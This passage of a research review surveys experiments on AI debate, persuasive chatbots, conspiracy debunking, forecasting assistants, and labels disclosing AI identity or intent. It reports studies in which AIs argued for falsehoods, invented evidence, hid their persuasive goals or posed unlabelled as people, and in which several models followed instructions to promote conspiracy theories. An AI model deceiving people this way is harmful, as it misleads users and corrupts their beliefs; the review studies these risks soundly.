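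People who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct in the main debate arm. But there were only 45 of them, and their improvement isn't significant after correction.

### Was debate better than consultancy?

Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy significantly but consultancy did not. This does not establish that debate was better, because two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. They write in their method section that they compared arms directly, using one test on final answers and another on each person's change. For human judges, though, they report only the comparison between the two debate arms, not one between debate and consultancy.

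The same two tests give mixed results when applied to the published counts. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, a gap that chance could easily produce (p of about 0.3). Accuracy improved by 19 points more with debate than with consultancy. This difference is clearer (p of about 0.04), but it would probably not be significant after correction for the many other tests in the paper. It also depends on the debate group's unusually low starting accuracy, ten points below the consultancy group's, which left more room to improve.

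Another difference between the formats is that consultancy judges could ask questions, while debate readers could not. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that this matters little, and any effect should have favoured consultancy. It still leaves a gap in the evidence about forums, where members would expect to be able to reply. Also, no group simply answered twice or read a neutral text about the topic, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from arguing and how much from 600 words of information.

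Debate also combines hearing both sides with hearing each side answer the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two with a condition they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this was the strongest of the alternatives to debate that they tried. A forum might therefore get some of the benefit of debate by posting two opposing cases side by side, but neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included such a condition.

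The largest doubt is whether consultancy is a fair comparison. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline, because nobody would knowingly use a fact-checker that was wrong half the time. They also let the AI choose which answer to defend. On questions with a hidden text, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and AI judges were more accurate when they heard from it alone than when it debated an opponent. But when the AI chose wrongly, judges caught the mistake much more often if an opponent was there to point it out. A lone AI convinced them about equally well whether it was right or wrong.

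A forum's choice between one AI and two should therefore depend on how reliable a single AI is. Debate makes most sense as a safeguard against wrong answers when operators can't tell in advance whether their AI is right. No experiment here compared debate with a single AI that tried to give people the correct answer and usually succeeded, which is the comparison operators need most.

### Related questions and confidence

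Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate on one question helps people answer another on the same topic. The 89 participants' accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. They take the similarity between 58.4% and the main arm's 57.6% as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but this experiment doesn't establish it, because 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing and the difference between the two arms could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

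People's confidence rose more with consultancy than with debate, although their accuracy improved only with debate. In consultancy, confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while accuracy fell slightly. Among people who read a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Similarly, in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after gained about 20 points of confidence under consultancy and 10 under debate.

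After a debate, people's confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher, 75% were right, compared with 61% of the whole sample. This confident group was still overconfident, but an operator could reasonably give their answers more weight.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and calculated what each group would have decided by vote. With simple majority votes, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases are significant (p = 0.028).

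Most of the improvement comes from the debate, which the voters read before voting. Voting then adds a little, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. If three people are each right 58% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 62% of the time. After the debate, weighting the votes produced the correct answer in two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority did, too few to show that weighting is better. Because the voters never saw a result, voting improved the calculated verdict but did not improve anyone's beliefs.

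Discussion changed what people saw but barely changed their accuracy. In one arm, two to four people who had read the same debate talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a difference of one person, and average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The results suggest that an operator who wants a single answer from people who have just read a debate loses nothing by counting their votes without a discussion first. They don't show that discussion is useless, because the chat was short and everyone had read the same 600 words, so members had few new facts to share with each other. The comparison with voting is also uneven, because the researchers scored votes by group and discussions by individual.

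### One person and two AIs

In the arm that most resembles a forum with AI participants, each of 105 people joined a separate chat room with two AIs after reading a debate, as people in the other arms did. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were each given one of the two opposing statements to defend and an invented demographic profile. Their opening arguments, written in advance, were already on the screen. The chat lasted three turns, and each contribution was limited to 50 words. Nobody told the participants that they were talking to AIs, so the AIs were unlabelled.

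The number of people who were right rose from 53 (50.5%) before the debate to 57 (54.3%) after it and 60 (57.1%) after the chat. None of these changes is significant. During the chat, nine people switched to the correct answer and six switched away from it. This net gain of three people is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 10, so the experiment rules out only a very large effect of the chat. Average confidence rose again, from 71 to 76.

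The AIs also changed their answers. Those given the true general belief picked the correct statement 99% of the time after reading the debate, but only 88% of the time after the discussion. A person in the chat could therefore see an AI abandon a correct position, which debaters with fixed positions would not do. In a useful follow-up, researchers would tell people that the others in the chat are AIs, tell half of these people which side each AI has been assigned, and include a group that spends the same time rereading the debate.

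### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AIs, and the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop isn't significant. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. This result is a reason to be cautious about Kenton and colleagues' use of AI judges as substitutes for people.

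The researchers then formed panels of three or seven AI judges, instructed some to start from the true general belief and others from the false one, and had them discuss the debate. In three-member panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panels had to reach consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

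This would be harmless if correct minorities held out longer than mistaken ones, but in single-model panels they tended to give in more often.

| Panel | Judges in a correct minority who gave up the right answer | Judges in a mistaken minority who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
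| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the reversal is statistically solid only in panels with seven judges, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the benefit could come from the personas, the models or both. All the judges were following instructions about what to believe, which may explain some of their apparent stubbornness.

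If a forum shows its members the verdict of several AIs, it is safer to use different models, collect their answers before they see one another's, and publish how many models gave each answer. When copies of one model give a unanimous answer, it may only be the answer that most of them started with.

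## Experiments on one-to-one conversations with a persuasive AI

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time left people no more accurate than before. An operator who knows the right answer can do better by having the AI argue only for that answer. Several trials show how far such an AI shifts people's beliefs toward the truth, and others show that an AI can shift them about as far toward a falsehood.

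### Debunking conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence and rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo, with all this in its instructions, then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group instead talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers presented it as neutral.

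Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the AI than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of about 20% from where people started. In the first experiment, 27% of the AI group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The AI group's beliefs had not recovered ten days or two months later.

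Believing a theory less makes people more accurate only if the theory is false. Two checks suggest that the AI wasn't just talking people out of whatever they believed. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and one as misleading. And when participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, the AI did not detectably reduce their belief in it. But only 1.2% of cases were of this kind, so that estimate is very imprecise.

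Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested the method on beliefs tied to prejudice. In a sample of 1,224 Americans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued with people who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories. Their belief fell 13.1 points more than that of a control group that discussed working from home, and 9.3 points more than that of people who only read, without reasons, that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Average belief among those who argued with Claude was 82 before the conversation, 67 right after it and 70 a month later. Because the control group's belief had also fallen by then, Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect remained. Opinions of Jews did not change overall, but they improved by 7 points among the 266 participants whose opinions were unfavourable at the start.

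Rebuttals of these theories had been published for years. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran similar conversations about new conspiracy theories within eleven days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 participants) and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Belief in the theories fell by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than in the control groups, respectively. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution.

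That makes accuracy harder to judge. Lower confidence was probably better calibrated when so little evidence existed, but this is a weaker result than persuading someone to give up a theory that investigators have disproved. Two months later, people who had argued with the AI about the Trump shooting were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt on his life, but the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

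### Which part of the conversation works

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of the debunking effect one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, but only by 3.8 when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Nothing else they tried made a detectable difference, including shorter replies, presenting the exchange as a debate and announcing beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds. But these comparisons could reliably detect only the loss of more than half the effect.

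In the second experiment, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons by 11.8, and an unrelated chat by 1.4. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for forums, where an AI fact-checker may be able to post only one reply.

However, that reply would be tailored to one member, and others may hold the same belief for different reasons. In Rabb and colleagues' study, 60% of the claims supporting the "Great Replacement" theory were each made by only one participant. After the two shootings, Costello and colleagues also showed some participants an untailored list of the known facts, which lowered belief by only about a point more than an unrelated chat did.

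Most believers still believe the theory after a full conversation. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If one person gave those ratings to a false theory, their Brier score would improve from 0.65 to 0.43, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering "50%".

### Arguing for falsehoods

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who was paid for persuading them. The persuaders argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the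 partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Those who talked with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the truth and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points with true arguments and lowered it by the same amount with false ones, so Claude was better at both informing and misleading. Averaged over true and false arguments, people who talked with Claude scored about 69%, slightly worse than people working alone.

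The truth had an advantage in this experiment. Claude's true arguments eliminated 41% of wrong answers on balance, while its false arguments eliminated 22% of right ones, but there were more right answers than wrong ones. At those rates, an AI improves accuracy if it argues for the truth more than 55% of the time. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a different mix of questions, people working alone got 75.3% right, and the threshold was 68%.

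Quiz takers also became harder to mislead. The success rate of Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while that of its true arguments did not fall significantly. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the correct answer after each question learned within a few rounds how much to rely on an AI. A forum can rarely give its members such quick feedback.

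Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adapted the debunking method to test whether an AI could also promote conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. Participants learned only afterwards that the AI had misled them.

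The table's quiz rows show the difference in correct answers, in percentage points, compared with people working alone. The other rows show the change in people's beliefs from before the conversation, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| AI | Gain when it argued for the truth | Loss when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (quiz) | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 (quiz) | 8.3 | 17.5 |
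| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only true claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

When not instructed to use only true claims, most of these models moved people about as far toward conspiracy theories as away from them. Equal movements in opposite directions do not have equal effects on accuracy. A person who is 55% sure of a false theory has a Brier score of 0.30. Becoming 13.6 points more confident worsens that score by 0.17, while becoming 12.1 points less confident improves it by only 0.12. However, very large changes were more often toward the truth. With safeguards removed, GPT-4o moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, and 7% when it argued for one.

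One participant was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, and their certainty rose to 99%. In a second conversation, the AI rebutted its own false claims, and their certainty fell to 10%. On average, too, such corrections left people less convinced than they had been at the start. But the corrections came immediately and dealt with each false claim in turn, whereas correcting a forum post would require finding everyone who had read it.

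Instructing the AI to use only true claims cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and did not detectably weaken its debunking. In about 15% of conversations, the AI failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would miss this, just as they would miss the problem with the town advocate's remark about hospital cases on Mill Road.

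The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote, even though it was allowed to invent evidence, and belief in those theories fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the same instructions in at least 88% of conversations.

In a forum, what members post afterwards also matters. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking the theory reduced the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while promoting the theory increased that share by at most 9 points, even with models that had greatly changed people's private beliefs. Participants may be more careful about what they say in public, which would slow the spread of a falsehood between members.

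*Confirmation bias* also found a clear advantage for the truth. People's accuracy rose from 56% to 69% after they talked with a model, and they moved further toward the model's guess when it was right. Someone who began 50% confident in the guess would move, on average, to 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If chatbots persuade people mostly by stating facts, stating more of them should make a chatbot more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other ways to increase persuasion on 76,977 British adults, with 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, and the study measured the persuasion effect by comparing them with a control group. The researchers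 also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models, but not the accuracy of what participants believed afterwards.

Models moved people by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction, and giving models personal information about the listener added less than a point.

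Training could add more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on past conversations to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. This added 2.3 points for open models and made one that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

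The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims. When an updated version of GPT-4o was instructed to emphasise information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved people by 15.9 points, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (six or seven) were inaccurate. Across all settings, the averages were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16.0% inaccurate, or about one false claim.

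The falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all settings, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model pushed to make many claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, an operator might lose little persuasive effect by asking for fewer claims and checking them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that replies of half the usual length contained a third fewer claims and were not detectably less effective at debunking conspiracy theories.

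### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

Hackenburg and colleagues could not score participants' final opinions as right or wrong, because policy questions have no established correct answers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the AI's influence with the opinion changes in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue after reading balanced briefings. It uses 65 proposals, such as building new nuclear plants or paying every adult $1,000 a month, from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The six models that talked with its 4,088 participants acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade.

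Across the proposals, the average change of opinion in the AI conversations was positively correlated with the change in the original poll, and the correlation was statistically significant both for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). These p-values do not measure how strong the correlation is, and the AI and the poll may still have moved opinion in opposite directions on some proposals.

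Agreement with a poll also doesn't show that opinions are accurate. Hewitt and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who disagree about a policy can still accept deliberation as a fair way to form opinions on it, and that participants in deliberative polls measurably gain knowledge. But the experiment didn't test whether people learned anything true from the AI. A poll and a model can share a mistake, too. If the experts who wrote a poll's briefing understated the cost of nuclear power, a model trained on the same sources would push opinion the same way.

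When the AI and a poll disagree, the AI may be better informed, because facts change after a poll. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for this reason. They accept that an AI could sometimes improve people's views by moving them away from a poll's result, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The comparison is more useful for detecting problems, such as a model that keeps moving opinion away from the polls in ways that benefit its maker.

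### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Researchers can score forecasts for accuracy once the events have happened. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six end-of-year figures, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of commercial flights (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone had an assistant that the researchers described as an AI. One version of GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. A second version was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

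Average error was 24% lower with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. The careful assistant did badly on a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the reductions were 41% with the careful assistant and 29% with the biased one, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

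The deliberately biased assistant helped even though its own forecast of sea arrivals in Europe was nearly six times the true number. This is probably because few people know such quantities as the number of flights in a day, and participants could type in any number, so even a poor estimate could save them from an absurd one. The result might not carry over to yes-or-no questions, or to subjects on which forum members already have reasonable views.

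AI forecasting has also improved since 2023. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. People can learn from the forecasts of an AI this accurate, but they can also make those forecasts worse.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) found signs of both in a pilot study. The 77 participants worked in teams of three, only some of which had an AI model, but gave individual probabilities for real events traded on the prediction market Polymarket. Ming then grouped the participants who had AI by how they had used it.

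| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than those without it and much worse than the AI models alone. The nine who used the AI to check a guess they had already made would have done better by answering "50%" every time. According to Ming, they used the AI to strengthen their own reasoning instead of challenging it.

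These differences don't show that one way of using AI causes better forecasts. The people who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and nine people is a very small group. Ming presents the study as a source of hypotheses for a larger trial.

Another 30 people worked with an AI that asked questions and withheld answers. Nearly a third of them reasoned through the problems with it, compared with about a fifth of those with an ordinary model, and they forecast almost as well (0.042). But people who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI, and users rated the experience 1 or 2 out of 10.

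## Experiments and surveys on telling people that the speaker is an AI

A label improves the accuracy of people's beliefs only if it makes them warier of an AI's false arguments than of its true ones. Few trials test this. Most measure how much people change their views, and adding an AI label to written arguments or conversations usually has little effect on this.

### Labels on written messages

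In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another that a "policy expert" had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

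The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Those labelled as written by an AI raised it by 0.11 points more than those without a label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those labelled as written by a human (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is significant, even though the AI label was new information to most people. Only 31% of those who saw no author thought that an AI had written the message. Older participants, however, were persuaded less by messages with the AI label than by those with the human label.

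"Expert AI model" is a more flattering label than a plain "AI" badge, which might make a message less persuasive. The experiment also measured persuasion, not the accuracy of participants' beliefs. Participants rated how accurate the message seemed, and the labels made no significant difference to those ratings either. But the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand, so the experiment couldn't test whether a label protects people from false messages.

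In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how logical comments were, and some of the comments contained fallacies. Among the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label, ratings of fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with a human label, 2.48 with an AI label and 2.35 with no label. Ratings of sound comments did not differ by label. Compared with no label, the human label therefore made people worse at spotting bad reasoning, and the AI label made them no better at it.

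This gives forums a reason to use identity labels. Members may well assume that an ordinary username belongs to a person, so an AI posting under one could get away with more fallacies than one labelled as an AI.

Labels have clearer effects on images and headlines than on arguments. In two experiments on social media posts with AI-generated images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that a label reduced belief in a post's core claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt labelled headlines even when they are true, because they assume that an AI wrote them without human help. This may be because people treat a photograph or headline as evidence that something happened, so its origin matters, whereas they can judge an argument by its content. Doubting true headlines because of their label would make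 people's beliefs less accurate.

### Labels in debunking conversations

If people trust AI because it seems impartial, debunking should work less well when they think they are talking to a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against each participant's belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and measured confidence in the belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

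Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and the "expert". Making GPT-4o sound more human made no difference either. The researchers never said outright that the expert was human, which weakens the comparison. In comments afterwards, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

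*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) got a different result with 554 British and American participants who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. The researchers introduced it as either an AI or a human (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training). They supported the deception with typing delays, occasional spelling mistakes and "office hours".

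Confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points more with the AI label, and 13.8 points more with the human label, than in a control group that chatted about the fire service. The researchers had predicted a larger fall with the AI label. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap between the two labels.

The size of the gap is doubtful, however. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the human label's advantage would have been about 1.7 points instead of 5.9. The researchers also suggest that health may be a special case, because people are warier of AI when the subject affects them personally.

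Since the beliefs in both experiments were mostly false, losing confidence in them generally made people more accurate. Labelling the speaker as an AI either had no effect on this improvement or reduced it. Neither experiment included an AI arguing for a false belief, so neither could show any benefit from being warier of an AI speaker.

### One chatbot under three disclosures

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the most direct comparison of identity disclosure with intent disclosure. Each of their 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments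 to the disclosure.

| | No disclosure | Identity disclosure | Identity and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement toward the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed at least once in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's claims that an automated check rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

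A difference that isn't significant may still be real, because an experiment can be too small to detect it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test to test whether the label's effect was negligible. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. They then ran one test for a reduction of 3.7 points or more and another for an increase that large, and the data ruled out both (p = 0.002).

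After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the label changed persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points. The 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, was well inside the limits. The label could still have an effect of up to about two points, or a sixth of the chatbot's total effect.

One likely reason the label made no difference is that people already knew the speaker was an AI. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% even remembered seeing a label. Prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because labels also made no difference in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where most of the people who were shown no author had not realised that an AI wrote the message. People may care more about what an argument contains than about who produced it.

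The ArgumentBot trial and the labelled AI notes on X are closer to a busy forum, where an AI may be harder to recognise. The ArgumentBot trial had both labelled and unlabelled arms.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions reduced its effect by 6.8 points compared with the identity label alone, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies. People looked harder for flaws in the arguments, found the chatbot more manipulative and felt colder toward it, but they were not significantly angrier. They did not cut the conversation short, and wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. However, all participants had to complete two rounds, whereas members of a real forum could scroll past the chatbot's posts.

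The disclosure covered the chatbot's goal, its methods and its instruction to hide that goal, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. A forum advocate that doesn't hide its goal might provoke less resistance. The effect could also fade as people get used to such disclosures.

### Would intent disclosure make people more accurate?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion, not accuracy, and disclosing the chatbot's intent may have made people less willing to accept true information. The automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate overall, so the disclosure made a case built mostly from true claims less persuasive. But the case was one-sided, so some resistance to it may have been sensible.

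If disclosure weakened true and false arguments by the same proportion, an AI would have to be right just as often as before to improve accuracy. It could be right less often if disclosure weakened false arguments more than true ones. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its false ones lowered it by 15.1. If disclosure removed a third of the gain and two-thirds of the loss, the gain would be 8.1 points and the loss 5.0, so even an AI that chose its side at random would improve accuracy slightly on average.

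Repeating the quiz could distinguish these possibilities. The researchers would randomly assign an AI to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and separately assign each participant to no disclosure, identity disclosure or intent disclosure. Participants would state a probability before and after the conversation, which the researchers would use to calculate Brier scores. The most important test would be whether intent disclosure reduces the harm from false arguments by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit from true ones. It would also be worth including an AI that argues for the wrong answer using only true facts, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that selecting facts one-sidedly is a more typical risk than lying.

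Telling people that the speaker is an AI might weaken false arguments more than true ones, because people who have seen the chatbot's instructions look harder for flaws, and false arguments should contain more of them. But people can also argue harder against something true.

### Warnings about political bias

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans about economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant then discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful. Agreement with the economists is a fair proxy for accuracy, although some of the six topics, such as whether a government's budget resembles a household's, are partly matters of interpretation.

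Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger warning added the possible political affiliations of OpenAI's founder, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party. On a scale of 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the milder warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. Among participants who had strongly held the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with the stronger one.

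The stronger warning therefore reduced a mostly justified correction by 28%. People who read it wrote more and argued more, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did after intent disclosure, so more arguing is not proof of better judgment. Because ChatGPT never argued for a misconception, the experiment does not show whether the stronger warning would have protected people better against false arguments.

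Political slant mattered much less in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026). Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, checked them with a chatbot and rated them again. The researchers instructed one chatbot to reflect left-leaning views and another to reflect right-leaning views, and limited each to matching news sources. Participants knew they were using chatbots and saw examples of the outlets each one used, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News, but were not told about the political instructions. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second each participant chose one.

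| Headline | Change in trust when the chatbot was right | Change in trust when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True, first experiment | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| True, second experiment | +1.09 | −1.02 |
| False, first experiment | −0.78 | +0.45 |
| False, second experiment | −0.85 | +0.27 |

Because the researchers knew which headlines were true, participants' trust in each headline roughly measures the accuracy of their beliefs. Whether the chatbot shared a participant's politics made no detectable difference to how much it reduced trust in false headlines. In the first experiment, true headlines that favoured the other party gained slightly less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant from the participant.

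The chatbots' correctness mattered far more. A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced participants' accuracy about as much as a correct one improved it. Participants benefited overall because the chatbots judged 80 to 91% of headlines correctly, helped by an instruction to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The researchers did not assign the errors at random, so the headlines that the chatbots got wrong may have been unusually ambiguous. The study also lacked a group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot.

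The two studies are compatible if people react more strongly to an explicit accusation of bias than to a slant they have to infer. This could be a problem for forums that name the model or company behind each account. The name helps members spot shared errors, but it may also bring a partisan reputation unrelated to whether a given post is true. When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one on their own side, so a forum that lets each member choose a fact-checker could end up with two sets of verdicts.

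### What the EU requires

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article does not prescribe a particular interface or require providers to disclose the system's goals, its instructions or whose interests it serves.

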